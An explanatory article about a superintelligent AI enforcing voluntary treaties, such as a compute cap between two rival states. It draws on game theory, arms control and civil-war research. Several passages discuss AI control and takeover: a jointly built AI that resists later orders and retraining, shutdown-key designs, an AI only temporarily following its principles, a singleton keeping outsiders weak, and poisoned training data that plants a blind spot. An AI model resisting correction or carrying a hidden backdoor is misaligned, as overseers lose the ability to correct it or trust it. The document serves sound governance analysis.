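# Superintelligence as a guarantor of voluntary agreements

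## What is a superintelligent guarantor of agreements?

A superintelligent guarantor of agreements is a hypothetical AI system that would enforce the agreements states and AI developers make with one another, but would have no authority over what those agreements contain. It is one proposal for how much power people should give a machine far more capable than they are. Under some other proposals, such a machine would govern by working out which rules are best for the world and applying them. By contrast, if several states agreed to limit a weapon or the computing power used for AI, a guarantor would enforce the limit, but the states would decide whether to have one and where to set it.

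Few authors have written about the proposal directly. Much of the relevant material comes from older work on why rivals break their promises, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has asked what a world under one dominant agency would look like.

### Power and mandate

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define machine superintelligence as general artificial intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and could bring revolutionary technological and economic advances across a very wide range of sectors, much faster than present-day civilization can. They assume for the sake of analysis that it will arrive. They think failures of coordination would be unusually dangerous in such a world. Developers racing to be first might skimp on safety research and refuse to wait for tests. Someone might also discover a cheap, easily built weapon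 that could destroy humanity, and containing it could require untried forms of global agreement and surveillance.

One possible guarantor of agreements is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine would also be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines that a singleton could go almost unnoticed from day to day, acting as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security.

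The word "singleton" describes how much power an agency has, while "guarantor" and "policy-maker" describe its mandate. A guarantor, however strong, enforces rules that others chose, whereas a policy-maker itself decides what rules the world, or some part of it, should live under. A guarantor that could only disable chips in two countries' data centres would not be a singleton, but one that could overrule any army would be, even if it used that strength only to carry out a treaty.

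### A treaty between A and B

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. States A and B lead the world in AI and distrust each other. They sign a compute treaty, that is, an agreement about the computing power that goes into AI systems. It has four terms:

- No training run in either state may exceed 10^26 operations.
- Each state declares all its AI chips.
- Each accepts monitoring of those chips.
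- A state that breaks the treaty loses chips.

Developer D, a company, works in A. State C has not signed.

Developers train an AI model by using a computer to feed it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until its outputs improve. One such process from start to finish is a training run. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The cap, 10^26 operations, is a hundred trillion trillion. AI chips are processors that do many operations in parallel. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach the cap, and 32,000 such chips working together would need about three months. Negotiators find computing power convenient to limit because a run of this size takes a building full of specialised hardware, which few companies can make.

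The terms resemble published drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a much stricter cap of 10^24 operations, requires monitoring of any run above 10^22, and relies on the concentrated chip supply chain to keep chips from disappearing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap and, as a pessimistic case, assumes that some states with a modest ability to develop advanced AI stay outside the agreement.

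Finke's paper also shows what a guarantor would be for by distinguishing two ways of responding to a violation. In one, the other signatories impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, as with most treaties. In the other, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Finke plans for a world without such keys, where the main reason to comply is the damage a violation does to a state's reputation. A and B want more than reputation to secure compliance, so they give a superintelligent system the means to take chips out of use and instruct it to carry out the treaty. The system might be one machine that they build together, or many AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a treaty, which *Mind The Gap* (2026), following Maas and Olasunkanmi, describes as "treaty-following AI".

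### Four tasks inside "enforcement"

Suppose D trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stops, and a month later trains the same model on new data with another 3 × 10^25. The total exceeds the cap, though neither period of training does on its own. Enforcing the treaty against D then involves four different jobs.

The guarantor has to verify what D did, which is a factual question but not always an easy one. Chips that train a new model can also run existing ones (inference), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats telling these two uses apart as the starting point of monitoring. With good enough instruments, the guarantor could establish how many operations D performed, when, and for what purpose.

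No instrument can settle whether D carried out one training run or two, because the answer depends on what "training run" means in the treaty, and someone has to interpret the text.

To find a breach, the guarantor must also apply the interpreted text to the facts, decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and say who is responsible. D did the training, but A signed the treaty, and A may have known about the training, avoided finding out, or been deceived by D.

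The penalty for violating the treaty is losing chips, but the treaty doesn't specify how many, for how long, or whether they should come from D or from A's other companies and its hospitals.

People could assign these jobs to different bodies. A superintelligence that only did verification would be a very good inspector, and A and B could leave the other three decisions, along with control of the chips, to humans. The full proposal gives the superintelligence all four jobs. The claim that an enforcer doesn't need policy judgment is most plausible for verification, and it has to be assessed separately for each of the other three.

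### From Hobbes to Bostrom

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements need force behind them, because covenants without the sword are but words. When two people exchange promises and one has to perform first, that person has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make breaking a promise worse for the breaker than keeping it. This sovereign also made the laws, judged disputes and decided on war and peace, and Hobbes held that these powers could not be separated from one another. The guarantor proposal assumes that a superintelligence could enforce agreements while leaving lawmaking to the parties.

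Hobbes wrote mainly about people within one state. In 1946 the United States proposed something comparable for states, the Baruch plan, as Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* (2014). An international agency under the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could break the agreement and then block enforcement. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and refused.

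Bostrom returns to the problem in Chapter 11 of his book, in the section "Unification by treaty". He considers a world in which several powers already have superintelligence. They could gain enormously by agreeing to avoid wars and arms races, but he finds two main obstacles to a deal.

Compliance is the problem that a guarantor would address. Two nuclear rivals may keep their bombs even though both would be better off without them, because each fears that the other will cheat. Inspectors cost money, may steal secrets, and may still miss a hidden arsenal. Bostrom does not assume that smarter machines make verification easier, since digital minds developing a new weapon would leave little physical trace. A leader could evade even reliable lie detection by ordering her subordinates to cheat and conceal it from her, then erasing her own memory of the order.

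Detecting cheating is sometimes enough, because a state that cheats will lose the treaty's benefits when the other side withdraws. In other cases, a state gains so much by cheating that it no longer cares about losing those benefits. For these cases, Bostrom proposes an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty even against its signatories. The signatories might come to trust the agency by jointly overseeing its design. Bostrom acknowledges that an agency able to enforce treaties on the vital security interests of rival states would in effect have to be a singleton, "a global superintelligent Leviathan". The guarantor of the A-B treaty would therefore need much more than an off switch if A would fight to keep its chips.

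The remaining obstacle is bargaining over terms. If two people could make a dollar by cooperating but each insists on sixty cents, they won't reach a deal and neither will get anything. Superintelligent negotiators might be able to bind themselves in advance in ways that others could verify, which could make the problem worse. The first to do so could commit to refusing any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing. The others could protect themselves by committing even earlier to reject unfair offers, but the advantage would still go to whoever committed first. Bostrom hopes that some norm of fairness would give the parties a natural point of agreement, but he doesn't claim to know that it would, and he allows that the result could be endless conflict.

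All of this happens before there is an agreement to enforce. Bostrom's agency would enforce a bargain whether or not it was fair, and would uphold a split of 99 to 1 as reliably as an even split.

### Why confine it to chosen agreements?

In the same book, Bostrom mentions in passing that a singleton might limit itself to enforcing certain treaty rules. A defender of the guarantor would say that this restraint is the point, because the content of the rules comes from consent and the machine therefore needs no theory of the good.

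This idea is familiar in international law. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice stated that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will" (text reproduced by Open Casebook). On that view, A and B are bound by the cap because they accepted it. They do not need to agree about religion, democracy or the ultimate purpose of AI, and the guarantor does not have to take sides on those questions.

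The idea also has a technical attraction, since a treaty seems easier to specify than a human value. Bostrom argues that someone who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms that ultimately reduce to computer code, and that fully specifying any plausible human value this way appears hopeless. A treaty is a few dozen pages. Building a system that reliably aims to uphold the treaty and nothing else may be very hard, but a defender of the idea can at least point to the text to say what success would be.

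The restraint might also limit the damage from mistakes. Bostrom observes that when one state goes bad, its rivals may overtake it and its people may leave, whereas when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. If A and B agree on a foolish cap, they can meet again and change it, but if a policy-making machine chooses a foolish rule, there may be nobody who can correct it. This argument holds only while the guarantor stays within its mandate.

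### Hidden policy and the limits of consent

The strongest doubt about this defence is that policy judgment may still be needed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that instructions to software acting on someone's behalf are often, if not always, ambiguous or incomplete, so the software has to interpret them and use discretion, which can mean departing from their explicit wording. A treaty is an instruction of this kind, and D's two stretches of training are a small example.

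*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a larger power. It proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories would agree on limits to computation, and the agency would receive usage reports directly from the hardware. The agency could also lower the limits where necessary, for instance to offset better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same amount of computation. If the guarantor cut the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, it would end some companies' projects and decide how much AI progress two countries may have, even if the treaty described the cut as maintenance. A defender can reply that A and B consented to this power when they wrote it into the treaty. Their consent answers the complaint that the guarantor seized the power, but it doesn't show that the guarantor can exercise it without its own view of how much risk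 is too much.

Consent also has limits. State C never signed the treaty. If the guarantor leaves C alone, C can buy chips, train past the cap and wreck the agreement. Finke uses an outsider catching up with the leaders as the representative case in which a signatory would want to withdraw. If the guarantor stops C, its authority over C must rest on something other than C's consent. D didn't sign either, although the treaty governs D's daily work. B's signature might also be less binding if A obtained it with a threat, though Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear could bind.

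## Why do rivals break or avoid agreements they would both prefer, and what could an enforcer add?

A and B need a guarantor only if something stops them from making and keeping a good agreement on their own. Political scientists have studied that obstacle mainly by asking why wars happen. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each state would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting, so the puzzle is why rational leaders don't find one.

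Fearon thinks the lack of a world government is not enough to explain why states fight. It explains why a state can attack, but not why it would prefer attacking to a split in that range. He considers three better explanations. Leaders may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may be fighting over something that can't be divided.

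### Private information and indivisible stakes

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is one of Fearon's examples of private information. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to get a better deal over Korea and Manchuria, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

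A and B could have the same trouble before they sign anything. If A's engineers have found a way to get twice as much out of each chip, A may hold out for better terms, but it can't prove its strength without revealing the method to B. An enforcer has no agreement to enforce at this stage. A trusted inspector might confirm that A's method works without disclosing it, but no inspector could measure how much A's leaders are willing to risk.

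Indivisible stakes are things like a throne, which only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since states can usually pay each other compensation, take turns or draw lots. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) goes further, arguing that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation at all. Suppose the territory worth 100 can't be split, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. War would then give A 48 on average and B 32. If the two states drew lots with the same odds instead of fighting, they could expect 60 and 40. Both should prefer the draw, but the loser will still have an army and may refuse to hand over the territory. An enforcer could make the loser comply, so it would remove this obstacle along with other commitment problems.

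### When one side is getting stronger

Fearon illustrates commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a man shot in the back can't retaliate.

A promise can also fail because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the disputed territory yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that and give the rest to the winner. A would win with probability 0.4 today but 0.7 from next year onwards. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year. If B waits, A can insist on at least what it would expect from fighting then, 0.7 × 80 = 56, leaving B at most 44. Even if A gives B the whole yield this year, B will attack if it cares enough about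 the years after.

A war today gives A 0.4 × 80 = 32 a year, so both states would have done better with a permanent even split, though B only slightly. But A will want to abandon that split as soon as it is strong enough to get 56 from war. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way whenever the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here A's expected payoff from war rises by 24, and peace saves 20. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, the shift would be 16, and B could do better by waiting.

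Fearon points out that B in this story fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to AI and claims that private information, and especially commitment problems, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Superintelligence might produce the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell's condition describes.

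An enforcer could hold A to the even split, but it would have to be stronger than A will be next year. If A's new strength came from a superintelligence of its own, an enforcer that could easily have controlled A when the treaty was signed might no longer be able to.

Concessions can cause the same problem when they are a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Similarly, a state that gives up chips to settle one dispute is weaker in the next. But Fearon notes that a rising state can also avert an attack by giving away some of its new strength. If A were growing dangerously fast, it could reassure B by shipping it chips, without any enforcer.

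Powell and Fearon differ on how much commitment problems explain real wars. Powell argues that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. He also doubts that better information would have prevented war in 1939, since Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Fearon is more cautious about commitment problems. He thinks fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

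### The compute treaty as a game

We can calculate what an enforcer would add to the A-B treaty. Suppose each state chooses every year whether to comply with the cap or secretly race past it. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B. If they play only once, both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

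If the two states play every year, each can threaten to race forever once it catches the other cheating. Let *w* be the weight that a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating raises a state's payoff from 3 to 5 this year but lowers it from 3 to 1 in every later year. The later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today, so they cancel this year's gain of 2 only if *w* is at least 0.5.

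Few governments value next year at less than half of this one, but *w* also depends on how likely the contest is to continue. If A's leaders discount the future by 10% a year and see a 50% chance that the contest will end within the year, *w* is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the threat fails. Slow detection also raises the *w* needed, to about 0.71 if a cheater can collect 5 for two years before the other side notices.

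The threat fails if cheating wins permanently, because the cheater then gets 5 every year and never faces the punishment. It can also fail when victory is uncertain. Suppose cheating has a probability *q* of winning permanently and otherwise leads to a race. The threat then deters only if *w* is at least 1/(2(1 − *q*)), which is two-thirds when *q* is 0.25 and 1 when *q* is 0.5. Since some discounting of the future is unavoidable, *w* is always below 1, so an even chance of permanent victory is enough to make the threat fail, as in the gunslingers' problem.

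If a guarantor detects cheating with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *F*, a state that cheats on a complier expects 5 − *dF*. Ignoring wrongful penalties, it does better by complying if *dF* is more than 2. A penalty of 4 is enough if the guarantor catches more than half of all violations, but if it catches only a fifth, the penalty has to exceed 10. Such a penalty deters cheating even in a single year, when neither state has any future cooperation to lose. It also deters A from racing when A expects B to race, because A would then gain only 1 by racing too. A can therefore decide to comply without predicting what B will do.

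Permanent victory also makes enforcement harder. If *w* is 0.9, getting 5 every year is worth 50 today and getting 3 every year is worth 30, so the expected penalty has to exceed 20 instead of 2. The guarantor also has to be able to impose the penalty, and a state that has already won may refuse to give up its chips. For violations of this kind, the guarantor would have to stop developer D's training run before it finished, because punishing A for the completed model would be too late.

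The penalty could also compensate the victim. If a state that raced while its rival complied had to pay the rival 3 units, the cheater would end up with 2 and the victim with 3, which is what the victim would have had if both had complied. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) applies binding contracts to AI agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It finds that contracts reduce the conflict between what is good for each agent and what is good for the group. This is evidence about how agents behave when contracts bind them, but it doesn't show how to make a contract bind states. In a simulation, the software that runs the game can enforce a contract automatically, and the agents can't bribe or attack it.

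### What inspection gives away

All of these calculations depend on detecting violations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't solve this problem by allowing inspections. In their model, if inspection had no side effects, some arms control deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's violation immediately and could respond as quickly as it would without a treaty. The treaty would leave it no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the cost of arming for as long as the treaty lasted.

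Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because of the side effects of monitoring. To check that A had kept to the cap, B's inspectors might have to go through A's data centres. They would learn where the buildings were, how they got their electricity, and perhaps which military systems ran on the chips. B could use this information to plan sabotage or an air strike. Monitoring therefore has to be thorough enough to deter A from cheating, but not so revealing that B would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If the least monitoring that would deter A is more than A can safely allow, the two sides can't make a deal.

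AI chips look like a difficult case. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the sites contain other secrets, or when inspectors have to look more closely because a weapon resembles civilian goods. Data centres often have both problems.

Their historical evidence comes from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to its fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how few military supplies it had, but the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers monitor some weapons without entering each other's territory, and most of their agreements covered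 such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely in period, weapons and countries. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The stakes were therefore high, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

One of their cases suggests what an AI inspector might do. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that each side's inspectors be able to visit the other's missile sites at any time, but American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The Soviet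 Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged that the system revealed enough.

An AI inspector could do the same for a whole country. It would examine everything in A's data centres and tell B only whether A had kept the agreement. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party that disclosed only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off in principle. They add that in practice it would have to be one that both sides trusted to report violations and that neither could penetrate. The United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq.

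Unlike a human inspector, an AI has no home government to report to, and the parties could erase its memory after each visit. But its short report solves the problem of inspectors who learn too much only if A and B can both trust the AI. If B receives only the word "kept", B has no evidence with which to check it, and A has to be sure that the AI has no hidden way of passing information to B. The parties would also have to fix the questions in advance, because if B could choose them, twenty yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, such as the location of a particular computer. And since the AI would see both states' secrets, it would be a better target for spies than either state's own data centres.

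If rivals could detect each other's cheating, they might not need an enforcer, as long as a state that detected cheating still had a way to respond.

### Guarantors in civil wars

Walter (1997) reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20% of civil wars. States that make peace can keep their armies, but rebels and governments often have to merge or disband theirs, and whoever disarms may then be unable to survive an attack. Walter argues that fear of such an attack prevents settlements even when the two sides have resolved the issues they were fighting over.

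To test this, she studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if the parties had bargained over it, both sides survived as political forces, and it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee was an outside power's promise to protect both sides while they carried out the agreement. The outside power could make the promise publicly without sending troops, or back it with at least 500 or at least 10,000 soldiers.

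All 6 wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with 2 of the 35 without one. This comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the 35 had no serious talks. Among the 17 wars with negotiations, all 6 with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, as did 2 of the 11 without one. Those two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, fit Walter's explanation fairly well, since neither side in either war had an organised army that could launch a surprise attack. Other explanations did less well. Wars in a military stalemate were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, but mediation and ethnic divisions had little or no clear relationship with the outcome.

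Walter herself raises the objection that outside powers may offer guarantees only where peace is already likely, and six cases can't rule this out. Her definitions also favour her theory. She counted a very large foreign army as a guarantee if it brought peace, so the definition partly assumes the result. In Laos and Vietnam, outside forces left after a settlement and the fighting resumed, but she lists these wars as cases without a guarantee, which makes it easier for guarantees to have a perfect record.

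The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. In Zimbabwe, the Patriotic Front rebels signed the 1979 agreement only after Britain promised to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops there until the new government was in place. Robert Mugabe, one of their leaders, later called the troops vital because they kept the Rhodesian army from attacking his men where they assembled. The force was too small to defeat that army, but attacking it would have meant attacking Britain and its allies.

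Force didn't always matter most. Sudan's 1972 settlement rested on a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, and on detailed terms that gave the south its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. Walter found that settlements with weak guarantees generally had strong power-sharing arrangements, while those with strong guarantees generally had vague ones. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether civil war settlements need forceful guarantees. Nicaragua's settlement, which Walter counts among her successes, had 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers. A and B might also manage with a weaker guarantor if the treaty left each of them able to defend itself.

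Walter thinks an outside power's guarantee is credible only if that power has its own reason to keep the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement, and some way of showing that it will act. Britain's reason was its old colonial ties to Zimbabwe, and Syria's was its strategic interests in Lebanon. A superintelligence might have more than enough force, but its reason would have to come from how people built it.

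The A-B treaty falls somewhere between peace among states and peace after a civil war. Both states keep their chips, so either could resume large training runs as soon as it caught the other cheating. A trustworthy inspector might therefore be all they need. The case for an enforcer is much stronger if they agree to destroy the chips, or if a single hidden training run could put one of them permanently ahead.

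## How could a guarantor be built, and could rivals trust it?

A and B would be giving a guarantor power over some of their most valuable technology. Before signing, each would want to know who controls the force backing the treaty and who can switch the guarantor off. The four designs below differ on both points, and range from software that only withholds help from a party that cheats to a machine that could defeat either state.

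### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

The most modest design creates no new power. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that each state build its AI agents to obey the state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. An AI agent is a system that can independently pursue a goal given in ordinary language, for example by searching the web and writing code. If a minister in A told such agents to organise a secret training run above the cap, they would decline and carry on with the rest of their work.

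The proposal responds to a problem that AI agents create. A government that wants to cheat today needs officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse, talk to a journalist, or worry about being prosecuted. An agent loyal only to the state has no such reasons to hold back. It might even breach a treaty without orders if it judged that doing so would help its state. If A's agent did this, B couldn't tell it from a deliberate violation by A, so A might act in good faith and still be unable to prove it. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which delegating a task to a machine increased cheating, and machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

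Treaty-following agents could ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between monitoring and secrecy, because B would mainly need to check how A had set up its agents and could watch less of what they did. They might also make long-term promises more believable. Suppose A offers B a share of its future AI profits if B accepts fewer chips. B will worry that A will stop paying once it is far ahead. If the agents that run A's treasury can't help withhold the money, A will find it harder to back out.

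Under this design, each state keeps its own army and chips and can switch off its own agents, so the guarantee is only as strong as A's dependence on its agents. If A's human engineers can run the training themselves, or if A keeps a second set of agents without the restriction, the treaty-following agents can't prevent a violation by refusing to help. Maas and Olasunkanmi also limit their proposal to agents deployed by states, which excludes those of private companies such as developer D, the most likely violator of the A-B treaty. A would have to require D by law to use treaty-following agents, and B would need a way to check that D complied. The design also assumes that the agents can interpret the treaty correctly, which is a separate problem.

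### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what rivals could do if each could inspect the other's decision-making perfectly. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a computer program to choose their actions for them. Each program can read the other's code before it acts.

We can apply this to a single round of the compute game from the previous section. The game gives each state 3 if both comply and 1 if both race. If only one races, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A hands in a program that complies if B's program is word for word the same and races otherwise. B can get 3 by handing in the same program. If B hands in anything else, A's program will race, and B will get at most 1. A faces the same choice, so neither state can gain by changing its program. Both comply, even though there is no third party to punish them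 and no later round in which to retaliate.

The same method can support a lopsided deal. Suppose the shared program has A race with probability 0.6 while B always complies. A can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and B can expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B will still prefer this to the 1 it would get by submitting a different program. Reading each other's programs helps with compliance, but it does not solve Bostrom's problem of bargaining over terms. The states also have to agree on a program beforehand, because if both submit programs that always race, neither can do better by switching alone.

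Word-for-word matching is fragile, since one extra space in B's program would set off a race. The programs could instead simulate each other and copy the result, but then A's program would simulate B's simulating A's, and so on forever. Later theorists solved this by having each program comply without simulating its opponent in a small share of cases, say 5%, and simulate and copy it in the rest. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average, and both comply. A state that always raced against this program would get 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 3 it could get by handing in the same program.

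Real states don't fit this model, in which the program makes the whole decision and nobody can change it after submitting it. A's president could ignore the program's recommendation. B would have to know that the program it had read was the one running A's data centres, and that A couldn't replace it the next day. Each state again holds its own force and its own off switch, but here the switch ruins the guarantee, because if A can turn its program off after B's program has read it, B has learned nothing about what A will do.

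### One machine for both sides

With a joint enforcer, neither state would control enforcement. The rivals would build or approve one AI system together and give it control of enough weapons or chips to uphold their agreement. The American states did something similar on a smaller scale when they set up a federal government with the force to bind them, but no world institution has ever won that much trust from rival powers. The hope is that an AI's builders could fix its rules more firmly than anyone can fix a general's loyalties.

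The most detailed picture of a joint enforcer comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. In both of its endings, the United States and China end an arms race by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. In the ending where the American developer slows down to fix its AI, Consensus-1's overriding task is to enforce the treaty, despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries start making chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI, and they replace their old chips at the same pace.

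The replacement is gradual so that neither side can gain by backing out halfway. Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing power each and have replaced 30% of it when A defects. A controls only 70 units, and it faces B's 100 plus the 30 on its own territory that now enforce the treaty. A could try to hide some data centres, but the more machines it has replaced, the more there will be searching for the hidden ones.

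This works less well if the two sides start out unequal. In the scenario, the leading American developer has about five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If A had 500 units and B had 100, A's remaining chips would outweigh its replaced chips and all of B's combined until A had replaced 40% of its chips, when each side would have 300 units. B would be wise to ask A to start first. These figures assume that all chips are equally useful in a conflict and that computing power decides the outcome.

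In the scenario, apparently nobody can switch Consensus-1 off by giving it an order. A and B could choose differently, but each option has a drawback. If either state can switch the guarantor off alone, a cheat will do so as soon as the guarantor tries to take its chips. If both have to agree, a cheat can't block enforcement alone, but a state that benefits from a malfunction can prevent its repair. For example, if the guarantor wrongly concluded that B was cheating and took its chips, A might refuse to help switch it off. If neither state can switch it off, they have to live with any mistake they made in building it. They could give shutdown keys to five neutral parties and require three of them to agree, but each state would count how many of the five were likely to side with its rival, as Stalin did with the Baruch plan.

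### Loyal to a treaty or to the good

In the scenario's other ending, the American developer doesn't slow down, and Consensus-1 has a different official purpose. The two governments believe they are getting an AI programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. An AI like that would be a policy-maker, because it would need its own view of what flourishing is. Some people have proposed actually building one, called "consensus ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which the United States and China would produce jointly and align to the good.

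A consensus ASI and a guarantor could have the same builders, run on the same chips and go through the same inspections. They would behave differently if A and B agreed on something that the machine considered harmful. Suppose A and B decide to raise their cap on training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^28. A guarantor would enforce the new cap. A consensus ASI might refuse because it thought runs that large were too dangerous, or it might have imposed a lower cap years earlier without asking anyone.

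Supporters of the idea would see this as an advantage, since a treaty can't anticipate every danger and the people who write it may be foolish. But A and B would first have to agree on what the good is, or agree to accept whatever the machine concluded about it, and they can sign a compute treaty without doing either.

### An institution that stays as it was built

A superintelligent guarantor would have to keep to its purpose for a long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Their argument is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would want such an institution.

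Computers can preserve information almost perfectly by keeping copies in many places and using digital error correction, which stores extra data to detect and repair damage. The AI that A and B approved at signing could therefore still exist, unaltered, centuries later. But an AI that never changed couldn't learn about new chips or new ways of cheating. In humans, learning can affect values, and if the same is true of AI, a guarantor's experience might gradually change its goals.

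Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that when something new or very important came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the AI in its founding state, explain the situation and ask for a decision. The explanation might sway the answer, so the institution could start several copies, brief them differently and let them argue. It would frequently reset the AIs that did routine work. Those that needed long memories would have supervisors with less exposure to the case. These supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but they could still stop a catastrophic one.

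A majority vote could correct any remaining random drift. If nine copies each had an independent 10% chance of deciding wrongly, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand cases. Voting doesn't help with a mistake that all the copies share. If the original came out of training with a distorted idea of what the treaty was for, all nine would vote according to it, and resetting them would restore it. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes only to correct drift that is effectively random. They regard giving an AI the right goals to begin with as a separate, unsolved problem, though they suspect people could solve it with enough time and effort.

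The institution is expected to last longest if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It would then have more force than anyone else. To stay dominant, it might watch others closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction or an institution of similar strength. Such a guarantor would have a reason to keep State C weak even if the A-B treaty didn't mention C.

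Nobody could switch the institution off against its will, but its founders could design it to accept being switched off under certain conditions. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for an institution whose values change only when certain people decide to change them. A and B could name themselves as those people, so that they could switch the institution off if, and only if, they both agreed to.

### What a rival could check

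All four designs require B to know what an AI will do. A modern AI's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. B could confirm that the weights running in A's data centres were the ones both states had approved, but it couldn't tell from them how the AI would act in a new situation. *AI 2027* explains that a company can train an AI on written principles and see that it seems to follow them, but can't rule out that the AI is following them only temporarily.

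Building the guarantor together doesn't remove this difficulty. If A's engineers supplied some of the training data, they could slip in examples that taught the guarantor to overlook a certain kind of building. B's engineers might not find them among trillions of words, and A would have the same worry about B.

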